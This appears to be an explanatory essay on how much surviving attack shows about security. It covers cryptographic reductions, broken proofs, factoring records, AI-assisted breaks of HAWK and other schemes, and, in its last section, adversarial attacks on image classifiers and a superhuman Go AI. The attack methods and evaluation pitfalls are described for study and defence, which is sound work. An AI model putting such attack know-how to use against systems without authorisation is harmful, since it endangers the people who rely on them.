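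*On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (Naor, 2003) ranks assumptions by how easily someone could demonstrate that they are false. Ideally, a designer could publish a small puzzle that anyone able to break the assumption could solve, and whose solution anyone else could check. In the table, ε is the success rate that an attacker must exceed to refute the assumption.

| Class | Work needed to check a refutation | Examples |
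|---|---|---|
| Efficiently falsifiable | Grows with log(1/ε) | Factoring large numbers is hard |
| Falsifiable | Grows with 1/ε | A generator is pseudorandom; RSA is hard to invert |
| Somewhat falsifiable | May require running the attacker's program | A block cipher such as AES is secure; most signature and encryption schemes are secure |
| None of these | No known method | A proof system is zero-knowledge |

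The top two rows differ greatly. If ε is 2<sup>−40</sup>, log(1/ε) is 40, while 1/ε is about a trillion. Anyone can check a claimed factorisation by multiplying the factors. One could challenge people to break a generator by publishing many pairs of strings, each with one random string and one from the generator, and asking which is which. A solver with a faint advantage over guessing would need a huge number of pairs to demonstrate it. An attacker on a block cipher may choose each message to be encrypted after seeing the previous results, so a fixed puzzle can't serve as the challenge.

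In Naor's view, a security proof is interesting if the scheme's insecurity would be hard to demonstrate but the proof relies on an assumption that would be easy to refute if it were false. When an assumption is easy to refute, someone is more likely to recognise and report a flaw in it. But that doesn't ensure that anyone has looked for one, and Naor acknowledges that ranking assumptions by how easily they could be refuted ignores the history of failed attempts, which is a major reason to trust an assumption.

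That history can be very short. Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, explain why few people attack a problem that somebody invented for one proof. A solution might invalidate the proof without breaking the scheme, and the designers could quickly publish a new proof based on a slightly different problem. The designers of one encryption scheme based on such a problem claimed at least 80 bits of security, meaning that an attack should take at least 2<sup>80</sup> steps. Other researchers solved the problem and recovered the private key in 5 minutes for one choice of parameters and 30 minutes for another. For a different scheme, with an intended 128 bits of security, it took a few seconds.

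### Loss in the reduction

The masking reduction is tight, meaning that the test has the same advantage as the attacker and takes about the same time. Many reductions are looser. Suppose a reduction turns an attack that takes T steps into a way to solve the underlying problem in 2<sup>30</sup> × T steps. If solving the problem takes at least 2<sup>128</sup> steps, then T is at least 2<sup>98</sup>. The 128-bit assumption gives only a 98-bit guarantee, and the proof doesn't rule out an attack that takes about a billion times fewer steps than solving the problem. A designer who wants a 128-bit guarantee needs a 158-bit problem, which usually means longer keys and a slower system.

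A loss of this size can arise when a scheme has a billion users and an attacker may be content to break into any one account. A typical reduction places the hard problem in one randomly chosen account and succeeds only if the attacker breaks that one, so its chance of success falls by a factor of about 2<sup>30</sup>. Sometimes the loss reflects a real weakness. Koblitz and Menezes describe encryption schemes that have security proofs for a single user, but on which the best attack becomes n times faster when there are n users to choose from.

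In other cases the loss leaves no guarantee. For one reasonable choice of parameters, a well-known reduction in lattice-based cryptography loses a factor of 2<sup>504</sup>. For a generator based on factoring, people had used a theorem about very large numbers to justify extracting 9 bits at each step with a 768-bit key. When Koblitz and Menezes put those values into the best exact theorem, the upper limit on the attacker's running time was a huge negative number, so the theorem guaranteed security against no attackers.

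A guarantee can also shrink because the definition of an attacker is too generous. In 2006, Bellare published a proof for a method of authenticating messages and concluded that, with a common hash function, the method was secure for up to about 2<sup>60</sup> queries. The proof used an attacker with a hint that exists mathematically but that nobody could feasibly find. The proof's assumption therefore had to hold against attackers with such hints, who are much stronger than attackers without them. Koblitz and Menezes redid the calculation for these stronger attackers and found that the proof guaranteed security for at most 2<sup>30</sup> queries.

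Damgård thinks that even a very loose reduction is valuable. If an attack that takes T steps yields a solution that takes T<sup>2</sup> steps, a 128-bit assumption gives only a 64-bit guarantee, which is uncomfortably low. But the reduction rules out efficient attacks that bypass the hard problem, and in practice design errors usually lead to attacks of that kind. Bleichenbacher, for example, broke an older standard for RSA encryption through a flaw in its design, without learning anything about how to invert RSA. With even a loose reduction from RSA, his attack would also have been a method of inverting RSA, provided the game gave the attacker everything he used, including the recipient's reactions to altered messages.

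### Where proofs have failed

Shoup wrote in *Why Chosen Ciphertext Security Matters* (1998) that proofs of this kind rule out all shortcuts, "even ones we have not yet even imagined". Since then, schemes with published proofs have failed in several ways.

A security proof can contain an error that goes unnoticed for years. OCB2 is a method of encrypting messages that also lets the recipient detect tampering. Its designer published it with a proof in 2004, and it became part of an international standard in 2009. *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue and Minematsu, 2018) showed that an attacker who had the encryption of just one message could forge another. Inoue and Minematsu had been rereading the proof for educational purposes, and when they noticed a small gap they first tried to repair it, because they were sure the design was sound. Within three weeks of their announcement, another researcher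 showed how to recover the full text of encrypted messages. A longer paper with the same title (Inoue, Iwata and colleagues, 2019) traces the failure to a component that is secure only under certain technical restrictions, which OCB2 did not always meet. Two related designs, OCB1 and OCB3, are unaffected.

For 14 years, nobody had reported an error in the proof. That was weaker evidence than it looked, since few people check such proofs closely. According to Koblitz and Menezes, authors usually put them in an appendix that conference reviewers are not expected to read. They list ten notable proofs in which errors stood for two to eleven years. An error in a proof doesn't mean the scheme is insecure. For some schemes on the list, the authors found a new proof, sometimes with a weaker guarantee. But one scheme turned out to be completely insecure, and its designers withdrew it.

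A correct proof covers only the moves that the game allows. In the game for the masking cipher, the challenger uses each seed once. If a sender uses a seed twice, anyone can combine the two encrypted messages so that the masks cancel, which reveals where the messages differ. The game also doesn't let the attacker alter a message on its way to the recipient.

TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, has been attacked more than once in ways its security proofs did not cover. In 2001, Krawczyk proved that its way of combining encryption with an authentication tag was secure, and assured users that current implementations were safe. The proof left out padding, the filler that TLS adds to messages before encrypting them. In 2003, other researchers recovered parts of messages by observing whether the recipient rejected altered versions because of the padding or because of the tag. A new version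 of TLS removed most of the timing difference between the two cases, and people judged the remainder too small to exploit. In 2011, Paterson and two colleagues proved the new version secure, but warned that the proof might not apply if an attacker could tell the errors apart. Two years later, Paterson and another colleague used the remaining timing difference in an attack.

Sometimes the proof is about a system slightly different from the one in use. In 2009, Lindell published a security proof for a method that two Bluetooth devices use to agree on a key. The devices exchange points on a curve, each with two coordinates. Each device then displays a short code, and their owner checks that the codes match. In Lindell's version the code depended on both coordinates, but in real devices it depended on only one. In 2018, Biham and Neumann used that difference in an attack that worked on every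 implementation and succeeded in a quarter of attempts.

Proof-checking software can catch errors in the reasoning, but it can't verify that the system in the proof matches the system in use. Researchers had analysed the current version of TLS by hand and with automated tools before Drucker and Gueron found a new attack on one of its options in 2019.

Many schemes use a hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short string. To make a proof possible, cryptographers often replace the hash function with a random oracle, an idealised function that returns a truly random output for each new input and the same output whenever that input is repeated. Such a proof covers only attackers who make no use of the hash function's internal structure.

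Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi constructed schemes that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with any real hash function. Damgård explains that schemes of this type are designed to detect whether they are using a real function and to do something insecure if they are. No sensible designer would build a scheme this way. Koblitz and Menezes argue that after more than two decades of study, every known failure of the random oracle model was contrived like this, so proofs that use the model are about as reliable as others.

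People who defend the random oracle model because nobody has found a natural counterexample are themselves arguing from a failed search. Goldreich questions whether researchers ever looked for one, and admits that he didn't. He would prefer to abolish the model, and notes that attacks people once dismissed as contrived have later harmed real systems. The lack of a natural counterexample is some evidence for the model, but how much depends on how hard people looked, which neither side has measured.

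### What the critics and defenders disagree about

The debate over what to conclude from such failures began in earnest with Koblitz and Menezes's *Another look at "provable security"* (2007). They argue that the theorem-and-proof style of mathematics often has limited relevance to cryptography and often produces confusing and misleading papers. They object to the word "proof" rather than to proofs themselves, because outsiders take the word to mean certainty and may see no reason to examine the system further. They prefer "argument", which an educated person might feel able to question.

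Goldreich replied that the critics' claims were "utterly wrong". He argues that cryptography needs rigour more than other fields do, because designers can't trust their intuition about an opponent who is trying to do something unexpected. When a scheme with a valid proof fails, he blames the definition of security. Damgård is milder. He lists much the same limitations as the critics but argues that reductions are useful anyway.

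The practical disagreement is about whether to complicate a design to make a security proof possible. Damgård considers an attacker who records all the encrypted traffic on a network and then breaks into some of the computers. Nobody had managed to prove that ordinary encryption keeps messages to the other computers secret, though it seems obvious that it does. A special type of encryption makes a proof possible but is much less efficient. Damgård accepts that practitioners will choose ordinary encryption, provided that they understand the risk. The special encryption may be unnecessary, or it may prevent an attack that nobody has thought of.

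Koblitz and Menezes reply that extra ingredients can also create weaknesses. In one family, nearly all the protocols known to be directly vulnerable to a certain hardware attack had been modified to avoid random oracles. A proof can also lead designers to remove a safeguard. Krawczyk dropped a check on public keys from an existing protocol because the proof for his new version didn't seem to need it. The proof was flawed, and some versions of the new protocol were open to the attack the check had been there to stop.

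These cases are good reasons to keep precautions even when a proof makes them seem unnecessary. They don't show that designers would do better without proofs, since schemes designed by intuition also fail. Goldreich believes schemes designed by intuition have failed far more often, but he gives no count.

### One problem for everyone to attack

The strongest case for reductions is that they let experts focus their search for flaws. Suppose experts have 3,000 hours to spend on each of ten schemes. If all ten reduce tightly to factoring, the experts can spend most of the 30,000 hours on that one problem, and each failure to solve it supports all ten schemes. Factoring is also simple to state, anyone can try it, and a solution is easy to check. The experts can spend the rest of their time on what the reductions don't cover, such as errors in the proofs and differences between the game and the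 real system.

Attackers benefit from this too, because they can learn from a proof which approaches to avoid. A fast method of factoring would remove the guarantee from all ten schemes at once, so confidence in them depends heavily on how much people can trust decades of failed attempts to find one.

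## How much does surviving years of expert attack show?

Cryptographers trust a design more the longer it has withstood attack, and they count long records of failed attacks, such as the one for factoring, among their best evidence. But years are only a rough measure of how hard people have searched for flaws. Some targets have weakened slowly and predictably for decades, while others survived for more than ten years before someone broke them on an ordinary computer.

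### Slow erosion

An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can read messages encrypted with the key. In 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of such products and offered cash prizes for factoring them. The contest ended well over a decade ago, but Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* describes enthusiasts who still work through the list.

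The best known method for numbers of this size is the general number field sieve. The work it needs to factor a number N grows roughly as:

exp[1.923 × (ln N)<sup>1/3</sup> × (ln ln N)<sup>2/3</sup>]

The last column of the table applies this formula.

| Key size in bits | First factored in public | Work, relative to 896 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1999 | 0.000004 |
| 829 | February 2020 | 0.15 |
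| 862 | 3 September 2026 | 0.4 |
| 896 | 19 September 2026 | 1 |
| 1,024 | Not yet | 30 |
| 2,048 | Not yet | 35 billion |

The 829-bit record took a team several months and tens of thousands of computers, and it stood for six and a half years. Then Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic broke it twice in 16 days. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that both used AI coding agents to adapt existing software to graphics processors (GPUs) and ran it on idle machines. Weis's computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026).

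By the formula, 862 bits needed only 2.6 times as much work as 829 bits, so six years without a new record is little evidence that it was hard to reach. Emmanuel Thomé, who was on the 2020 team, told Scientific American that he would have expected a factor of about three, and that the feat was "certainly feasible". The prize money was no longer on offer, and apparently nobody with enough machines had thought it worth the effort.

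The case for 2,048-bit keys, the usual minimum today, therefore rests on people's failure to find a much better method than the sieve. The recent records did not end that failure. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks them, attributes them to "faster engineering, not a math break". At Weis's rate, a 2,048-bit key would take about a trillion GPU-years, while a 1,024-bit key would take only about 900, which is within reach of a large company. The estimate for 1,024-bit keys is probably too high now, because AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, have found methods that need less computation to factor these keys and to forge signatures made with them. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

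When security erodes slowly, people have time to react. Nadia Heninger, another member of the 2020 team, says in *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020) that regular records are necessary for updating recommended key sizes. Keys that nobody updates become worthless. In *I’ve factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…* (2026), McPherrin describes using a home desktop, for fun, to factor a 512-bit key that the Netscape browser trusted in 1999 for verifying the identity of websites.

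### Sudden collapse

A large quantum computer could break RSA, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been running public competitions to find replacements. Researchers broke two of the leading candidates in 2022.

Rainbow, a signature scheme from 2005, had become one of three signature finalists when Ward Beullens published *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* in February 2022. His attack recovered a secret key at the lowest security level in 53 hours on average.

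SIKE, a method for agreeing on a secret key, was built on a 2011 design called SIDH. In July 2022 NIST advanced it to a fourth round of study. Within weeks Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it completely, in about an hour on a single processor core (*Post-quantum encryption contender is taken out by single-core PC and 1 hour*).

These figures cover only running the attacks. Finding them took expertise that many capable people had already applied without success, so an attacker in 2021 could not have recovered a SIKE key just by paying for an hour of computing. But users had no series of results, like the factoring records, from which they could tell that a break was near.

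In both cases the weakness was in something the designers had added to a simpler problem. Two people using SIKE each had to publish the positions of some extra points to arrive at the same key, and the attack used those points. The general problem behind SIKE, without the extra points, is still unsolved. Rainbow added layers to an older scheme, UOV, to make it more efficient. UOV is still a candidate on NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* page. Years of failed attacks on the simpler problems were therefore weaker evidence for the security of SIKE and Rainbow than they seemed.

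The attack on SIKE also relied on a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997. That theorem, the attack's main ingredient, had been available for all eleven years, but few of the people attacking SIKE knew its branch of mathematics well.

### HAWK

HAWK was a signature scheme with small signatures and fast signing. Its designers published it in 2022 and later entered it in a NIST competition. The first round began in June 2023 with 40 candidates, and the second began in October 2024 with 14, according to the PKI Consortium's *Update on the NIST standardization of additional signature schemes* (2025). HAWK was one of nine candidates that advanced to the third round in May 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes this as two rounds of expert review over two years, though nearly three years passed between the submission deadline and HAWK's advance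 to the third round.

HAWK's public key gives the lengths of some vectors in a high-dimensional grid (a lattice) and the angles between them. The secret key is the vectors themselves, and anyone who finds a set of grid vectors with the same lengths and angles can forge signatures. To keep the keys small, the designers built the grid from a highly structured number system, which tends to introduce symmetries.

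Researchers had already found problems there. In 2024 Luo and colleagues discovered a symmetry that broke one of HAWK's original assumptions, and the designers amended the assumption to exclude it. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) then proved in *HAWK* that anyone who knew another symmetry of a suitable kind could recover keys with about half as many bits of work. They knew of no such symmetry, and thought their results gave some confidence in the amended assumption.

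Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found the symmetry. In HAWK's number system every number is a combination of powers of a number called ζ. Earlier attacks of this type had all used the symmetry that replaces ζ with 1/ζ, as far as Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, are aware. The new attack replaces ζ with −ζ:

1. From the public key alone, the attacker constructs a second lattice with half as many dimensions. One of its shortest vectors describes how the secret key changes when ζ becomes −ζ.
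2. The attacker finds the shortest vectors with a method published by Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's own designers.
3. The attacker uses van Gent and Pulles's method to turn the right vector into a working key.

The step that needs the most computation is searching for short vectors, which by a common estimate takes about 2<sup>0.292β</sup> operations in β dimensions. For HAWK-256, a small version that the designers published for people to practise on, the attack reduced β from 211 to 129 and the number of operations in one search from 2<sup>62</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup>. (Anthropic gives 2<sup>64</sup> instead of 2<sup>62</sup>.) Straznickas and Weis then recovered two HAWK-256 keys in a few hours each on one server.

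Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in computing, which would have paid a cryptanalyst for 20 weeks at the $125 an hour Schneier assumed in 1998. The person in charge had studied theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on project management. Several copies of the model worked together, and one rejected the key idea as infeasible before another made it work.

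Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June 2026 and announced it on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day. On 25 June, four other researchers had published a different attack, which they thought might be far faster. Markku-Juhani Saarinen tested it with the help of AI models and describes the results in *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026). It succeeded in 17 of 2,467 attempts at n = 8 and in none of 51 at n = 16. The smallest real version of HAWK has n = 256. One of the attack's unproven assumptions was wrong. So in early July, the public record showed one more failed attack on HAWK, even though its designers already knew about a successful one.

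### How close people had come

The researchers who knew HAWK best were not astonished. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, Ducas says that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. Van Gent thinks his own work with Pulles was one modest step short. Someone reached similar results without the model later the same week, although finding an attack is easier after hearing that one exists. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) gives better evidence that Mythos was not uniquely able to do this. It describes a weaker attack on HAWK by a different route, in a draft dated 17 July that a researcher later said GPT-5.6 had produced with little human guidance.

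If three or four attacks on a scheme nearly succeed, that is a reason to expect another to succeed, so it should lower confidence in the scheme even though it has survived them all. NIST seems to have seen the danger. In its May 2026 report, it asked for more analysis of the lattice problem in HAWK's particular number system, which is where the flaw turned out to be.

The attack did limited damage. It reduced the estimated number of basic operations needed to break HAWK-512 from 2<sup>150</sup> to at most 2<sup>108</sup>, and HAWK-1024 from 2<sup>288</sup> to at most 2<sup>182</sup>, but all of these are far too many to carry out in practice. It does not work on Falcon, a related scheme that NIST is standardising, and as of July it did not affect other lattice-based schemes. Some other number systems lack the symmetry. Ducas says "we went one step too far" in pursuing efficiency. In his view,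 people could still use HAWK securely, but it would no longer be efficient enough to compete.

HAWK's record was therefore good evidence against a complete break that takes little computation, like the one that ended SIKE, and so far nobody has found such a break in HAWK. It was much weaker evidence for the exact security levels the designers had claimed, because those levels assumed that the best attack known at the time was close to the best possible.

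### Old bugs in well-read code

Flaws in widely used software can go unnoticed for many years. Techzine reports that Mythos found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers. One in OpenBSD, an operating system known for careful security reviews, was 27 years old, and one in FreeBSD was 17. Millions of people had run this code, but using a program is hardly a search for flaws. Many programmers had also read parts of it, though a reviewer who checks what a function is supposed to do may never consider what happens if someone deliberately sends it strange data.

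Mythos also produced 181 working exploits for the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. An exploit is an attack that uses a flaw, and a tester can build many from the same one, so this isn't a count of new flaws. This matters for judging how much the searcher has improved. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research institute Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in discovering them.

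A long list of discoveries can't settle that question by itself. A company that spends far more than usual on searching old code will find old bugs even with last year's tools. To measure the improvement, someone would have to give the older model or a human team the same code and budget. Reviewers missed the 27-year-old bug all that time, but that doesn't mean only Mythos could have found it.

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, concluded from its work with Mythos that a program's defects are finite and that defenders can now hope to find them all. The first part is true of any finite program, but Böhme and Falk's results make the second harder to believe, since they found that each additional bug took exponentially more machines. A better searcher moves along that curve faster or starts on a new one, and it is hard for the people searching to tell whether they have found nearly all the bugs.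 If Mythos stopped finding bugs in Firefox, Mozilla would know that this model, used in this way, had found all it could. Mozilla would learn more by trying a different model. By then, programmers would also have added new code, which may contain new bugs.

Still, Mozilla can fix a bug and keep the browser, an advantage HAWK's designers lacked. Each bug it finds and fixes makes it a little more likely that if the next search finds nothing, no bugs remain.

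### What the years were made of

In the cases above, the number of years a scheme survived predicts very little. SIKE was broken suddenly eleven years after its original design, and Rainbow after seventeen. It matters more how many people seriously tried to break a scheme and whether they tried different approaches.

Factoring does well on both counts, because success would bring fame and mathematicians have approached the problem from many directions. HAWK had a smaller group of specialists, who also had many other candidates in the contest to attack. As late as December 2025, NIST was still asking people to try to break the schemes (Liu, 2025, *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*). The specialists who did attack HAWK's lattice problem kept using the same symmetry. Because they share a blind spot, ten papers that all use 1/ζ provide almost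 no evidence about attacks that use −ζ.

Rewards affect who tries to break a scheme. In 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates began a contest to break small versions of McEliece, an encryption scheme from 1978, offering $10,000 for each of the harder puzzles. It labelled each puzzle by how much work crude trial and error would take, so puzzle 252 would take about 2<sup>252</sup> steps. By the deadline in May 2024, nobody had solved one above 83. In 2026 Saarinen solved five puzzles labelled from 129 to 252, using a method that came out of his experiments with AI. Puzzle 252 took about six minutes on a laptop. He notes that the five solutions would have been worth $50,000 two years earlier.

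The unclaimed prizes had suggested that these puzzles were hard. In fact, as with FEAL, they showed that nobody had found the right method for the money. The labels were no guide either, since number 129 took four and a half hours on a large server, far longer than number 252. (Saarinen's method works only for particular parameters, which the standardised version of McEliece does not use.)

### Why a better searcher reopens old results

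A null result from 2015 is still evidence about what people could find with the tools of 2015, but a safety claim made today has to cover today's attackers. If they can find flaws that the earlier searchers were all likely to miss, the old null results are almost no evidence against those flaws.

Finding a flaw in one system should also change people's estimates of the risk in others. The company in the earlier example initially estimated a 30% chance of a flaw. After many failed searches, the remaining risk was 2% with a 5% blind spot and 18% with a 50% one. If the company considers both sizes equally likely, its estimate is about 10%.

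Now a new kind of searcher, which can find flaws in the old blind spot, examines someone else's system with a similar record and finds a flaw. That result was about eight times as likely if the blind spot is large as if it isn't, so the company should now be 89% confident that it is large. The company's estimate for its own system rises to 16%, although nobody has examined that system again. If the new searcher had found nothing in the other system, the estimate would have fallen only to 9%. To lower it much further, the company would need the new searcher to examine its own system.

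How much one scheme's fall should lower confidence in another depends on how similar their records of surviving attack are. HAWK's fall is a strong reason to look again at other recent schemes that a few specialists have examined, especially ones with unusual structure. It is a much weaker reason to doubt factoring, which has had far more scrutiny. There, AI has so far produced versions of known attacks that need fewer resources. The same goes for AES, the standard cipher, where Mythos improved an attack on a cut-down version but did not break the full cipher.

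The designs most at risk are probably those that few people ever attacked. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* reports that two Claude models independently recovered the full key of SpoC, a complete encryption design, with only two queries. Another Claude model found an error in the security proof of a scheme called KINDI, along with a working attack. Neither design became a deployed standard. Many industrial products and embedded devices rely on private ciphers that have had even less scrutiny, though before 2026 their owners could truthfully have said that nobody had ever broken them.

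## Does adversarial training protect against attacks that were not tried?

In adversarial training, developers attack a model while they are still building it, whereas cryptographers usually attack a finished design. The developers train the model on the inputs that fooled it, then search for more. When the search stops finding failures, they would like to conclude that the model can also withstand attacks that nobody has tried.

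Researchers developed adversarial training mainly on image classifiers, neural networks that name what a picture shows. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples, pictures with barely noticeable changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer.

### A search inside a search

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as two nested problems:

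min<sub>θ</sub> E<sub>(x, y)</sub> [ max<sub>δ ∈ S</sub> L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

x is a picture, y is its correct label, and θ stands for the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss L measures how wrong the network is. S is the set of changes δ that the threat model allows, for example changing each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. In the inner problem (max), the adversary looks for the allowed change that makes the loss largest. In the outer problem (min), the developer looks for weights that keep this worst-case loss small on average over all pictures (E).

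Solving the inner problem exactly would give a guarantee. The usual loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. If the worst allowed change to a picture leaves the loss below ln 2 (about 0.69), p is still above one half and the network still answers correctly. No other allowed change can raise the loss further, so no allowed attack on that picture can succeed, whatever method the attacker uses.

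But nobody can check every change. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos, has 3,072 colour values per photo. If each can move up or down by as much as 8, there are about 10<sup>3,780</sup> possible changes. Mądry and colleagues therefore used a local search. One training step on CIFAR-10 goes as follows:

1. The program takes a batch of labelled photos and makes a random allowed change to each.
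2. It calculates the gradient of the loss, which shows whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss. It moves each value by 2 in the harmful direction, and pulls back any value that is now more than 8 from the original.
3. It repeats the second step until it has done it seven times.
4. It adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss on the altered photos.

This takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training, because the program calculates seven gradients for the search and one for the adjustment.

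The search finds one harmful change, and the worst change is at least as harmful. The loss from the change it finds is therefore a lower bound on the worst possible loss, but a guarantee needs an upper bound.

Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that the two were close. They restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The searches found many different changes, but all did about the same damage. By the rule of three, fewer than about 3 in 100,000 starting points around each picture lead to a much more harmful change, with 95% confidence. That bound doesn't limit an attacker who has another way to find a rare change, as with the secret phrase in the earlier example. The researchers conjectured that no attack based only on gradients would do much more damage, but acknowledged that isolated, more harmful changes may exist.

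Their network labelled 87.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photos correctly. Its accuracy fell to 50.0% under the seven-step search used in training and to 45.8% under a 20-step search, so the longer search found some failures that the training search missed. The strength of the search used in training mattered much more. When the researchers allowed large changes and trained a network against a one-step search, it learned to handle the few changes that this search produces but had no resistance to the longer search.

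### Defences that disabled the search

A defence can make the gradient useless without removing any adversarial examples. Following a gradient is like climbing a hill in fog by feeling which way the ground slopes. If the hill is made of flat terraces, the climber stops near the bottom, though the hill is just as high.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference. Their developers claimed that the defences withstood attackers with full access to the network, but none had a mathematical proof. Seven hid the gradient, some by design and some by accident. The researchers built attacks that got around this within each defence's own threat model, defeating six of the seven completely and one partly. Accuracy under attack fell to 0% for four, and to 5%, 9% and 55% for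 the others.

The network from Mądry and colleagues was one of the two that did not hide the gradient. Its accuracy under the new attacks was 47%, close to the figure its designers had published. The inference held up here, since outside experts looked for a much better attack and didn't find one. But the claim was modest, because it covered only small changes to each colour value and the network still got more than half of the photos wrong under attack.

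Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a search is failing for the wrong reason:

- A one-step search beats a search with many steps.
- An attacker without access to the network does better than one with access.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples where the gradient search finds none.
- Allowing much larger changes does not make the attack more successful.
- The attack sometimes fails even when it may change the picture without limit.

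The last sign of a weak attack is high reported accuracy against changes so large that no classifier could withstand them. An attacker who can change every colour value by more than half the scale can turn any picture into the same plain grey, leaving a classifier no way to tell what the picture showed. Yet Mądry and colleagues found an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy when the attacker could change values by 70% of the scale. The attack used in that paper must have missed changes that would have fooled the network.

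Interpreting a null result requires checks like these, which test the search rather than the system. However, passing all five proves little. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) report in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had started to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, although some defences hide the gradient without showing them.

### Better tests, same result

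An adaptive attack is one designed against a particular defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no papers on new defences used adaptive attacks in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. The team then attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had survived their designers' adaptive attacks. The new attacks at least partly broke all thirteen and showed that most gave no protection at all.

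The attackers needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the designers had tried. Many designers had reused an attack that had broken some earlier defence, without working out how to change it for their own. One of the thirteen defences was designed to hide the gradient, two years after Athalye and colleagues had shown why this fails. In twelve cases the designers acknowledged that the new attack worked, and in the other they did not reply.

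The failure of all thirteen defences shows that the designers' own failed attacks had little power to detect flaws, even when the designers knew the field and followed its guidelines. Designers also have less reason than outsiders to keep looking, because they would lose a publication if an attack succeeded. The result doesn't show that every such defence is worthless. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, and even if they had been a random sample, the result would be compatible with about one defence in five being sound.

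Several of the thirteen defences combined a new idea with adversarial training, and many of these combinations were *less* robust than adversarial training alone. The new idea weakened the search that produced the training examples, so the network learned from weak attacks and did not resist stronger ones. The same effect can make tests of the defence unreliable.

### A Go program that loses to a bad player

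KataGo is the strongest freely available program for Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. It plays far better than any human. It learned by playing against itself, which is a kind of adversarial training because each copy is trained to beat the other. Enthusiasts and professionals had also been using it since 2019 and, as far as anyone knows, had not found a serious weakness.

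In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. The first version won 99.9% of games when KataGo chose moves without looking ahead. The researchers then added a simple rule to KataGo that blocked this adversary's strategy, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

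The researchers then trained a new adversary against the patched program, using about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. It exposed a much deeper weakness, KataGo's failure to protect a large ring of its stones. The adversary won 97% of games when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, enough to play well above human level, and 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million.

The adversary loses to amateur Go players. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned its strategy from its games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. Other people have used the strategy against several other leading programs. Years of self-play had therefore left the programs with a shared weakness, and more games of the same kind did not remove it.

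The developer responded by starting a small share of KataGo's practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions typical of the attack. In one test, the adversary's wins fell to 0 out of 50 games. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47% of games with a variant of the same strategy.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was the developer's own defence, after much more training. The second was nine rounds of training in which an adversary looked for a way to win and KataGo then learned to stop it. The third was a new Go program built on a different type of neural network, a vision transformer, to test whether the old type caused the weakness.

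| Defence | Games won by earlier adversaries | Games won by adversaries trained against the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on attack positions | 0% | 92% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent | 81% and 90% |
| Different type of network | 2.5% | 78% |

(The programs looked ahead by different amounts in these tests, so the rows are not directly comparable.)

An evaluator who reused the earlier adversaries would have judged all three defences successful. The new attacks also took little computing. The adversary with a 92% win rate needed only 8% as much computing as the defence, and the one with an 81% win rate needed less than 5% of the computing used for its opponent. Most of the new attacks were variants of the old one that look much the same to a human player. Tseng and colleagues point out that people can easily teach a beginner to defend against the whole family, whereas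 KataGo learned to stop particular versions.

Even a newly trained adversary can give a misleading null result. The one that won 81% of games won only 4% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, and more training did not help. On its own, that result made KataGo look nearly safe at that setting, but another adversary, which used more computing power, won 42% of games when the same version of KataGo examined 65,536 positions. During the nine rounds, three adversaries also did badly against the versions they were supposed to beat, which made those versions look strong. The final adversary beat all of those versions, so the researchers concluded that the three had got stuck.

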